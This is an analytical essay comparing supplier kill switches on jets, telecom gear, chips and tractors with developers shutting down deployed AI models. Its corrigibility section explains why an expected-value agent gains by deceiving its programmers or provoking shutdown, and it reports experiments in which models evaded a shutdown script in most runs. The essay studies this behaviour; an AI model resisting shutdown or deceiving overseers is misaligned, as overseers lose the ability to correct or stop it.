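# Product kill switches and the shutdown of deployed AI: where the comparison holds and where it fails

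## What is a kill switch, and what does it mean to shut down a deployed AI?

A kill switch is anything that lets someone other than the user remotely stop a product or service from working. Buyers of fighter jets, telecom equipment, computer chips and farm machinery have resisted kill switches, mostly because they feared that the supplier or its government would use them for coercion. Companies that build large AI models now want a similar power over models that customers already use, for safety reasons, they say. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) made an early case for this power, arguing that testing before release will miss some dangers and that outside researchers keep finding ways to make a released model more capable than it was when its developer tested it.

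A developer shutdown occurs when a developer withdraws, suspends or throttles an AI model that customers already use. It is a safety shutdown if the developer does it to stop harm that the system itself causes or makes possible. A supplier uses a cut-off as leverage when it imposes or threatens one to make a buyer or its government do something unrelated to the product's safety. The same mechanism serves both purposes, and a customer who loses service may be unable to tell which one is behind it. Support denial is a slower method that achieves much of the same effect without a switch. The supplier withholds parts, updates or data until the product is no longer worth using.

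### Four features of a switch

In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues that stopping a machine is more an institutional practice than an engineering one, although the phrase "kill switch" suggests a piece of engineering. On this account, someone must have the authority to stop the machine, and some evidence must justify doing so. When a supplier can disable a product remotely, the four features that matter most are who controls the switch, what may trigger it, whom it affects, and whether anyone can undo the shutdown.

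The anti-theft lock on a phone is a simple kill switch. California requires one on smartphones made since July 2015. Under the California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 22761* (2017), the maker of the phone or of its operating system must supply a mechanism that blocks calls, texts and web browsing by an unauthorised user. The phone's authorised user, normally its owner, controls the lock for use when the phone has left their possession, and may turn the feature off at any time. The lock affects only that handset, which can still make emergency calls. It must be reversible, so that an owner who recovers the phone can restore it. The statute also allows for a government agency to request an interruption of service through the same mechanism, subject to a separate law.

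The purpose of a kill switch depends on who controls it. In *Kill Switches and Remote Control*, an early essay on electronics that obey outside commands, Schneier warned that talk of wireless devices on aircraft and in hospitals was a distraction, and that media companies wanted control over equipment other people had paid for. Reversibility gets less attention than it deserves. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None gave a complete account of when a stopped system may restart.

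### How a model reaches its customers

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a developer's options after release depend on where the copies are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum from internal use to full publication. Three points on that spectrum matter for shutdown.

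A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers reach it over a network. The weights never leave those servers (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The developer can therefore monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). A government can also cause a shutdown. In June 2026 the US used export control, the legal power to forbid giving goods or technology to foreign persons without a licence, to bar foreign nationals from the two newest models of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

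In an isolated deployment, a copy of the model runs inside a customer's closed network. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) uses Anthropic's Claude models in this way, and the two have fought in court over what the company can still do to them. A Pentagon memorandum of March 2026 warned that Anthropic could try to disable its model, or alter its behaviour, during military operations. Anthropic denied that it had any means to do so. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told a federal appeals court it had no kill switch for a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found the company's evidence on this point unrebutted. Once Anthropic hands the model over, it cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users type. It also cannot patch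 the model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. The company's limits on what the Pentagon may do with the model existed only as contract terms. The developer's remaining option seems to be to withhold the next version, which is a form of support denial and works slowly.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can run it and nobody can recall it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two such models, warns that attackers could retrain them for harmful ends and that OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. A developer can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) mentions local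 data storage, customisation and control over version changes as benefits for customers, who must handle deployment and maintenance themselves. Control over version changes means that the developer cannot switch off the version a customer is running.

### Forms of developer shutdown

A developer that keeps control of a deployed model can restrict it without shutting it down. O'Brien and his co-authors sorted the available measures into five categories: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often users can access the model, removal of capabilities, bans on certain uses, and full shutdown. The measures that matter most to a customer differ in how widely they apply and how they end.

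| Form | What the developer does | Whom it reaches | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Caps the number of prompts, calls or users | All customers, or chosen ones | The developer lifts the cap |
| Blocking one customer | Closes an account or bars a group | That customer, and anyone relying on its product | The developer restores access |
| Suspending | Stops the model from answering for a time | Every customer, except any on an approved list | The developer restores service |
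| Rolling back | Replaces the current version with an earlier one | Everyone using the current version | The developer issues a repaired version |
| Retiring | Takes the model off the market for good, and may delete it | Every customer | It ends only if the developer kept the weights and changes its mind |

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions this update in explaining why the spread of open weights is irreversible. OpenAI could change what every customer was using because it hosted the model, but if it had published the weights, it could only have asked people to stop using them.

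US legislators have considered much the same measures. Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). As drafted, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest hosting companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, to suspend a single account and to shut the model down altogether. It would also have regulators consider milder steps, such as throttling and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. A weaker or older model that takes over is called a fallback model. The company would have to preserve the model's weights after an emergency order, which would keep the shutdown reversible. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists two further bills on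 controlling AI systems in September. Congress had passed no law on stopping AI when Perez completed his study in early October.

Even the milder measures cause problems for customers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that shutting a model down, or changing it after release, conflicts with the stability that people who build on it need. A company may have tuned its prompts and checks to one version, and the fallback will behave somewhat differently. O'Brien's group warned that full shutdown could break customers' applications, and that in certain industries the disruption might cause deaths or serious economic harm.

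### Three separate questions

People discussing AI shutdown often conflate three questions: whether the developer can stop the model, whether the model accepts being stopped, and whether the customer accepts that the developer can stop it.

The type of deployment determines most of the answer to the first question. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can spread its activity over many machines, and Perez warns that stopping it in one place may leave it running in another.

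Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed that such a system must tolerate shutdown, must not manipulate its programmers, should repair its shutdown button or at least report the damage, and must make any new agents it builds corrigible too. They then showed why this is hard to arrange for an agent that maximises expected value. In an invented example, continued work is worth 100 to the agent, shutdown is worth nothing, and there is an even chance that someone presses the button. Deceiving the programmers lowers the value of continued work by 5 but cuts the chance of shutdown to one in ten. Honesty then has an expected value of 50 and deception 85.5, so the agent deceives. If shutdown is worth 200 instead, the agent gains by provoking its programmers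 into pressing the button. If provoking them also lowers the value of continued work by 5 but raises the chance of shutdown to nine in ten, it has an expected value of 189.5, against 150 for leaving things alone. Both incentives disappear in this example if shutdown and continued work are worth the same, but Soares and his colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

Researchers disagree about how far real models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When told to comply, two of them got round the shutdown in 2 per cent of runs or less, but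 the third, Grok 4, still did in 72 per cent. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad concludes that the evidence does not yet show that models would resist where a catastrophe was at stake, and that designs meant to guarantee compliance make models perform worse.

Whether a model is corrigible doesn't determine whether customers will accept the developer's switch. A perfectly corrigible model on a closed military network will shut down for the network's administrators, but the developer can't reach it. A model that resists shutdown will still stop if it runs on the developer's own servers and somebody cuts the power. Both issues depend partly on who has the authority to order a shutdown. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines corrigibility by reference to "authorised humans"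 and notes that the developer, deploying organisation and end user may all have conflicting claims on the same model. Someone has to decide whose order to stop is legitimate, and buyers and suppliers are partly arguing about this.

Product kill switches are relevant to whether customers accept a shutdown. We can learn little from them about corrigibility, which is whether an AI accepts being corrected or shut down, because products like tractors don't resist being switched off. Customers may object to someone else making the decision, but they don't object to stopping as such. In August 2026, for example, TechTarget, a publisher for IT managers, advised chief information officers to consider provisions for intervening in AI systems when they negotiate with vendors.

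### The argument from analogy

The older cases suggest a pessimistic argument about AI:

1. Buyers of weapons, telecom equipment, chips and machinery resisted kill switches held by their suppliers.
2. A developer's power to shut down a deployed model is a kill switch held by a supplier.
3. So buyers of AI will resist developer shutdown.
4. Buyers who resist can turn to systems that no developer can stop, and enough of them will do so to move the market.
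5. So the market will favour AI systems that nobody can stop.

If the argument is sound, much of AI safety planning depends on a power that customers will pay to escape. O'Brien and his colleagues urged developers to keep control over access to their models so that they could correct mistakes after release. They also foresaw that customers whose applications broke might leave cautious companies for competitors. According to the argument from analogy, customers might also leave because they fear coercion. The argument also implies that a safety shutdown could make later ones less effective, since each would prompt some customers to move to models the developer can't shut down. They would not have to give up much to do so, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

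Premise 1 is a historical claim, and a critic could argue that buyers complained but kept buying, or that they objected only to switches held by suppliers they already distrusted. The phone lock is controlled by the phone's owner, so it isn't a counterexample.

One objection to premise 2 is that a hosted model is a service. Unlike the owner of a jet, the customer of a hosted model subscribes to work that the developer must keep doing, so a shutdown looks more like refusing to continue that work than interfering with someone else's property. A model can also endanger people who had no part in the sale, and its developer may discover the danger only after release. For isolated deployments, the district court's findings make the premise false as stated, and models with open weights have no kill switch.

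Other critics can accept both premises and still reject step 3. In their view, buyers feared coercion and would not have minded a switch that could serve only safety. This objection works only if the developer goes beyond assurances of good intentions and makes a credible commitment, which is a promise others can believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the developer.

Premise 4 concerns what unhappy buyers do. Open-weight models may be too weak for the job or too much trouble to run, and a company that has built its operations around one hosted model may complain but stay with it. Legislators could also narrow the choice by requiring that someone be able to stop any powerful model. The AI Kill Switch Act, as drafted, is narrower. It would apply to companies that offer models through a hosted service or something similar, but not to companies that only publish weights.

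## Why did buyers resist remote shut-off in weapons, telecom equipment, chips and machinery?

The first premise of the argument from analogy is that buyers resisted kill switches held by their suppliers. The evidence for it comes from a handful of well-known disputes, including four over the F-35 fighter jet, Huawei's telecom equipment, Nvidia's AI chips and John Deere's farm machines. Buyers objected in all four, but for different reasons, and some of the loudest complaints had little effect on sales.

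### The F-35

In early March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence support to Ukraine. News outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain soon asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35, a Lockheed Martin stealth fighter flown by several European air forces. The rumour of a kill switch was older than the pause. It resurfaced because Europeans had less confidence in the American government, not because the aircraft had changed.

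Much of the denial came from buyers. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said on 5 March that he had no indication that the F-35 could be shut off remotely. Two days later the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jet from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin referred reporters to these two statements. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office issued a flat denial on 18 March, according to a news article on Lockheed Martin's website.

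*You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an analysis by the defence news site TWZ, found no evidence of a kill switch either, but argued that withholding support would have the same effect. Many of the jet's electronic components are sealed units that the user's country can't repair and must send back to designated facilities. Before a sortie, a US-run computer network loads each aircraft with a data file on enemy air defences, which is used to plot the route least likely to expose the aircraft. Laboratories in the United States prepare these files, and US policy bars most customers from testing their own files outside the country. A country that lost this support could keep its jets flying for a while with stored and cannibalised parts, but they would be easier to find and shoot down.

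In 2019 the US set a precedent by expelling Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and blocking delivery of jets that Turkey had already paid for. Only Israel has negotiated the right to run its F-35s outside the American network, with its own software and maintenance, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

Buyers had some reasons not to fear a shut-off. TWZ noted that grounding an ally's fleet through the network would breach contracts and could damage the whole programme. It also quoted a retired British air commander who said the dependence was mutual, since BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the US. Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst in London, thought critics were wrong to focus on the F-35's data files, because a country that also relies on the US for targeting, communications and munitions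 has bigger problems.

Portugal's defence minister said on 13 March that the US might limit the use, maintenance and components of the F-35. Three days later, Canada announced that it was looking at alternatives to its order for 88 of the jets. President Macron offered France's Rafale to anyone having second thoughts. The article on Lockheed's website attributes the unease mainly to President Trump's tariffs and threats, and treats the kill-switch rumour as cover for expressing it openly. Spain ruled out the F-35 that August. But Britain had announced an order for twelve more in June, and Denmark decided to buy another sixteen in October. They most likely kept buying the jet because they had no substitute. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it.

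### Huawei

In telecoms, British officials had a similar fear about the Chinese government. In January 2020 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, published its reasons for treating Huawei as a high-risk supplier. The centre said China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could allow Beijing to order Huawei to act against British interests. It also expected Chinese state hackers to keep attacking Britain, and it considered Huawei's engineering poor. A government review in 2019 had already identified the main routes to harm: functions hidden in the equipment, the remote access that suppliers keep for maintenance, and national dependence on any one supplier.

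Huawei denied that it would ever harm a customer. Its chairman offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments, and since 2010 the company had paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where British specialists inspected its code. But Britain's case against Huawei rested on what China could order the company to do in future, and neither good past conduct nor an inspection that found no problems could rule that out.

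Britain at first kept Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its networks and capped its share of the rest. In July 2020 it banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Britain gave up Huawei partly because the United States had denied the company support. New US sanctions, which triggered the ban, had cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could no longer vouch for whatever Huawei would use instead.

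### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, faced opposing demands from two governments. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* described a plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, for rules to track exported AI chips. His plan also included rules to stop a chip from starting up without the proper export licence, which would have been a true kill switch.

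The bill that followed ten days later, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), mandated only location checks at first. But it also required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The department could add further mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate, a power that would make the leverage problem clear to a foreign buyer.

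China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited the American lawmakers' proposals and said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely. Nvidia denied having any such access. Washington had already shown that it could cut off the supply of H20s without disabling any chips, by blocking sales in April and allowing them again in July.

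Nvidia set out its position at greater length in early August, in a statement that Export Compliance Daily (2025) covered on the 7th. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers who found a way into a built-in switch could disable hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and much else. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a backdoor for officials that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The statement also compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts phone-locking features because they are optional software that the user controls.

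By then, Congress had begun to back away from the idea of a switch. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July 2025, added that nothing in the bill should be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This clause leaves open what the department might do under its other powers, so supporters overstate it when they present it as a ban. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, states that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

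The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether an exported chip has been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to impose such checks. Inspectors could count the chips on site, or software could locate them by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and waits for the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 2 milliseconds puts the chip less than 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip look more distant, but can't make it look nearer without copying the chip's identity to a machine closer to the server. These checks don't stop a chip from working, but the department could require stronger mechanisms after a study due within two years of the bill's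 passage. A buyer would therefore be accepting rules that had not yet been written.

The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), published the next day. Congress still had to publish the combined text and vote on it.

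Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, linked the change to a wider overhaul on the eve of hearings in Congress. Tom's Hardware reported, when the software was still optional, that it could only monitor chips and that Nvidia could not use it to switch off even a smuggled one. Nvidia has therefore compromised on consent, which was half of its argument in 2025, but not on disabling chips.

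It is hard to say how much the suspicion of kill switches cost Nvidia. The company took in 17 billion dollars from China in the financial year ending January 2025, and it now tells investors to expect nothing from sales there. US export limits and China's wish to build its own chips would explain much of that fall even without any fear of kill switches.

### John Deere

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, took 27 farm machines from a John Deere dealership. CNN reported that they were worth nearly $5 million and that some were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves discovered that someone had locked the combine harvesters remotely. Many people applauded the lock, which had worked for the rightful owner against an invading army and had hurt nobody.

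The shutdown also proved that Deere could disable its machines remotely. The writer Cory Doctorow warned that anyone who hacked or coerced the company could use the same power against working farms. US farmers already had a different complaint about Deere's software, that digital locks forced them to wait for an authorised dealer to fix machines they owned. Deere told the US Copyright Office in 2015 that the buyer of a tractor has only an implied licence to run its software.

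Deere argued that open access would let owners override safety features and emissions controls. In January 2023 it signed an agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' group, promising wider access to manuals and diagnostic tools. The dispute continued, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Deere two years later for monopolising repairs. The theft at Melitopol gave critics a vivid example, but American farmers did not fear that Deere would stop their harvest to win a political concession.

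### A switch proposed for safety

The Melitopol lock did roughly what Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had proposed for weapons eight years earlier. In the summer of 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured Mosul, along with three Iraqi army divisions' worth of American equipment, and used it against Kurdish defenders. The US then had to bomb its own tanks and vehicles. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American, Zittrain asked whether manufacturers should build in a way to disable such weapons remotely. Unlike a product recall, which deals with a defect, this would disable working weapons because the wrong people had them.

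In one of Zittrain's designs, a missile launcher or tank would have an expiry date, and satellites would regularly broadcast a coded signal that extended the date once the weapon had checked the code. If the weapon were stolen, the signal would cease and the weapon would stop working at the next expiry, without needing a stop command. Zittrain thought existing digital authentication was good enough, and pointed to the codes that already guard American nuclear weapons. He worried more that a switch might be triggered when it should not be, for example because an enemy had hacked it.

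Zittrain then considered who should hold the switch. The army that bought the weapons could hold it, as a phone's owner does with a phone lock. The UN Security Council could hold it and use it only after a vote, which any permanent member could block. The government that supplied the weapons could also keep it, which he saw would turn weaponry "into a service rather than a product". In that case, he expected many buyers to go elsewhere, while others would find that only the US was willing to sell to them.

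The proposal's purpose was safety from the start, but whether buyers would accept it still depended on who held the switch. Giving the switch to the buyer removes most of the objection, but then it protects only against thieves. It doesn't help when the buyer misuses the weapon or disagrees that there is any danger. Zittrain also saw a risk for supplier governments, which might sell more weapons because they trusted the switch and regret it if whoever captured the weapons learned to bypass the switch.

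### Was leverage the main objection?

Three complaints run through these cases, and asking what would satisfy each of them helps to keep them apart.

Critics who regard a kill switch as a security hole fear that hackers will operate it, so trusting the official holder doesn't reassure them. Only a switch that nobody could break into would satisfy them, and the Clipper Chip is a reason to doubt that anyone can build one.

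People who have paid for a tractor think they should decide when it runs, so they would object to a supplier's kill switch even if it were perfectly secure and the supplier meant well. They can be content with a kill switch they control themselves, as phone owners are.

How much buyers fear that a switch will be used as leverage depends on who holds it and what that holder might want. Better security makes this problem worse, because a buyer under pressure can't disable a tamper-proof switch. Buyers will stop worrying only if the holder has no motive or no means to pressure them.

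By this test, leverage was the main objection to the F-35. Portugal's minister was worried about what an unpredictable ally might withhold, and the controversy began with a decision about Ukraine. Leverage was also central to the objections to Huawei, although the British analysis gave weight to careless engineering, and a state that shuts down an enemy's network in wartime may want to cause damage more than to win concessions. The main objection to John Deere concerned ownership.

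Nvidia is the hardest case to classify. Its statement relied on security and ownership and barely mentioned coercion, but Nvidia is a seller, and an American company has little to gain from telling customers that its own government might coerce them. The Chinese regulator said it was protecting users' data, but it also cited remote disabling and bills in Congress, so it seems to have been more worried about American leverage than its cybersecurity language suggests. Beijing may also have welcomed a reason to favour Chinese chips.

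The supplier's leverage was the main objection when a government, or an industry its government was protecting, depended on a foreign supplier, but not for private buyers at home. Even governments that feared this leverage often bought the product anyway when nothing else on the market was as good.

### Lessons that AI could confirm or refute

*A supplier's denial does not reassure a worried buyer.* If this is right, a buyer who objects to a switch will keep objecting after the supplier denies having one, until something else changes, such as the contract or the buyer's ability to check. Portugal and Canada voiced their doubts after the Belgian and Swiss denials, and Huawei's assurances failed even though inspectors were reading its code. But the evidence is lopsided, because buyers who believe a denial seldom make news. The Belgian and Swiss authorities did appear to be satisfied. A worried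 customer who dropped the matter on the supplier's word alone would be evidence against the lesson. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic in 2026 despite a similar denial, and did not drop the matter.

*Depending on a supplier is enough to worry buyers, even without a kill switch.* If so, proof that a product has no switch should shift the argument to parts, data and updates rather than end it, as happened with the F-35 within days. Buyers should also worry most about products that decline fastest without support, which TWZ expects to be the most advanced ones. If the same holds for AI, customers running a model on their own closed networks will still worry about losing the next version. This prediction would be wrong if they stopped worrying once they knew that the developer could not reach their copy.

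*The supplier's government matters to buyers as much as the supplier does.* Buyers' alarm should therefore rise and fall with relations between governments, even when the company and its product stay the same. The F-35 fits this closely, and so does Nvidia's H20 chip, which the US government blocked and then released within a few months while Nvidia could only comply. A supplier can promise not to use a switch, but it can't promise that its government will never order it to. This lesson would be overstated if foreign buyers came to trust one American AI developer much more than another because of how each had behaved. It should also apply less to domestic buyers, as it did to Deere's American customers, who were arguing with a company and had no foreign government to fear.

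## How does stopping an AI model differ from disabling a product?

The lessons from jets, telecom equipment, chips and tractors apply to AI only as far as a developer shutdown resembles a product kill switch, and the two differ in at least six ways. Most of these differences should make buyers more willing to accept a shutdown, though often by less than they first seem to. But the difficulty of checking whether a model is dangerous should make buyers much less willing.

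### The source of the danger

A working F-35 is no threat to the air force that owns it, so a supplier who grounded it would take away a useful aircraft and give nothing in return. An AI model can harm its users and people who have never heard of it. If a hospital's model starts recommending the wrong doses, the hospital wants someone to stop it. Customers should resist a shutdown less when it protects them.

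Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that hospital IT leaders now design a kill switch for an AI tool before they launch it. Heavy industry has long used similar safeguards. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University, compares the idea to the automatic systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous.

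The hospital and the refinery control their own switches, however, so we can learn little from these examples about a switch that a supplier controls. A bigger difficulty is that much of the danger from AI comes from what other customers do with it. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* mentions extortion campaigns in which criminals used Claude against organisations in 17 countries. Withdrawing the model would have protected the victims, but an accountancy firm using the same model would have lost its service because of crimes it had no part in.

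The June 2026 shutdown also concerned misuse. The government feared that attackers would use a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, to find weaknesses in software. But defenders use the same ability to repair those weaknesses. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that European banks and hospitals would be less safe without the models.

Stopping an AI model is more like disabling an older product when the concern is misuse. Zittrain's proposal to disable captured tanks also dealt with a working product in the wrong hands, and he still expected many buyers to reject a switch controlled by the supplier's government. The two cases therefore differ mainly when a model malfunctions in the customer's own work, rather than when a stranger might misuse it.

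### A service rather than a good

A jet keeps working after delivery unless something interferes with it or it wears out, but a hosted model works only while the developer or its cloud partner keeps answering requests. The developer can stop the model by no longer serving it, without needing hidden code or a secret radio link.

Two of the complaints about product kill switches don't apply to a hosted model. Nvidia warned that hackers could find a switch inside a chip and disable hospital scanners, but a hosted model adds no such switch to the customer's equipment. Farmers objected that they had paid for their tractors, but customers of a hosted model never owned it. They also know that no model will stay available forever. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes how one company moves its customer-service software between models, reports that models are retired and replaced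 roughly every 12 months.

The F-35 shows the limits of this argument. Europeans feared that Washington would stop sending parts and data files for the jet, which is also a refusal to continue a service, and that fear didn't depend on a hidden switch. A customer of a hosted model is, if anything, more exposed, because it has nothing left to run when the model goes offline, while an air force can fly on stored parts for a while.

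More people can stop a hosted model than can disable a product. Feldgoise and colleagues list interventions at several levels, from the chips and the data centre to the network and the software, and note that the developer may not control the one that matters. A customer has to trust the developer, the cloud company, and the governments that can give orders to either company.

Foreign customers once had some reason to think that a service was less exposed to US government restrictions than a chip. As Rozenshtein explains, export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over a network, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such use. The June order was the first to use export controls against access to an AI model. Whether or not the order was lawful, foreign customers can no longer count on the old practice.

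The customer doesn't have a copy of a hosted model, so the complaints about security and ownership that apply to product kill switches don't apply to stopping it, though the complaint about leverage still does. Isolated deployments and open-weight models don't differ from products in this way, because the customer has a copy.

### Who loses the model

When a developer withdraws a hosted model, it usually withdraws it from everyone, including customers in its own country, and loses the revenue. Withdrawal should therefore be a poor means of coercion. If a developer with a hundred customers withdrew a model to put pressure on one of them, it would lose all of the model's revenue and anger the other ninety-nine.

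Christakis uses a version of this argument to deny that the June order was a kill switch aimed at Europe. Americans lost the models too, and on this view Washington probably wanted them offline for everyone. Export control was the strongest legal tool immediately available, and it happens to distinguish people by nationality.

The argument did not reassure foreign buyers. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a kill switch, and politicians from rival French parties drew similar conclusions. In India, Kohli (2026) acknowledged in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that American citizens had also lost access, but still treated the order as a threat to other countries' sovereignty.

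These critics had a point even if Christakis is right about Washington's motives. The order named only foreign nationals, so a developer able to sort its users by nationality could have kept serving Americans. Access also returned selectively. Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the government first let Anthropic restore one of the two models, Mythos 5, to a group of American organisations. A source told Reuters that there were more than a hundred. Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, objected to "the government picking the customers".

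A developer can also block accounts one by one, which costs far less. In the example above, cutting off a single customer would cost the developer 1 per cent of the model's revenue. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that will stop an incident, such as blocking the network address of someone who is abusing a commercial model, or that person's access to it. This spares innocent customers, but a coercer needs the same precision. A developer that learns to identify its customers to keep criminals out will find it easier to cut off one company or one country.

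The prospect of lost revenue deters only the party that would lose it. A government that orders a shutdown doesn't lose the developer's income, although it may worry about damage to its AI industry. The wide reach of a withdrawal therefore offers some protection against a developer that might want to coerce a customer on its own initiative, but very little against a selective block or a government order.

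### Finding a replacement

A supplier's leverage depends on how long the buyer would have to go without the product. Bronk thought Britain would need a decade to build a credible air force without the F-35. A company that sends simple requests to a hosted model can often redirect them to another supplier within hours.

For ordinary conversation, the replacement may do about as well. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested every pairing of nine models on 200 sampled conversations per benchmark, with one model conducting the conversation up to the last turn and another taking over. On questions about a passage of text, the worst switch lowered the score by about 0.04, and another raised it by about as much. Switches between versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference. On a benchmark where instructions build up over several turns, switching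 mainly affected how well the new model followed the required format and the earlier instructions.

Small differences between models matter more for agents, which act on their instructions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents still followed their rules after coming under pressure. The rate was 97.1 per cent with the model Gemma and 93.8 per cent with GLM, so an agent moved from Gemma to GLM would break its rules about twice as often, in 6.2 per cent of cases instead of 2.9.

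Much of the work of switching models is changing the software around them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 17 of the 20 deployed agents it examined in detail relied on proprietary frontier models. Engineers had fitted their prompts, tests and supporting code to a particular model, so even a more capable replacement could perform worse. In a wider survey, 59 per cent of agents used several models, but one may not be able to replace another because developers often give them different jobs.

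*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes a company that handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. Connecting a new model is relatively easy, but the company developed a formal procedure for changing models, partly because a good replacement can score badly on a prompt written for its predecessor.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is the best test of removing a deeply integrated system. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on military networks, said swapping the models themselves was simple. Rebuilding the connections, passing security reviews and retraining staff would take much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's characteristic mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

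In March, the head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026). Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, because it had built them with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others put off switching because they expected the dispute to end.

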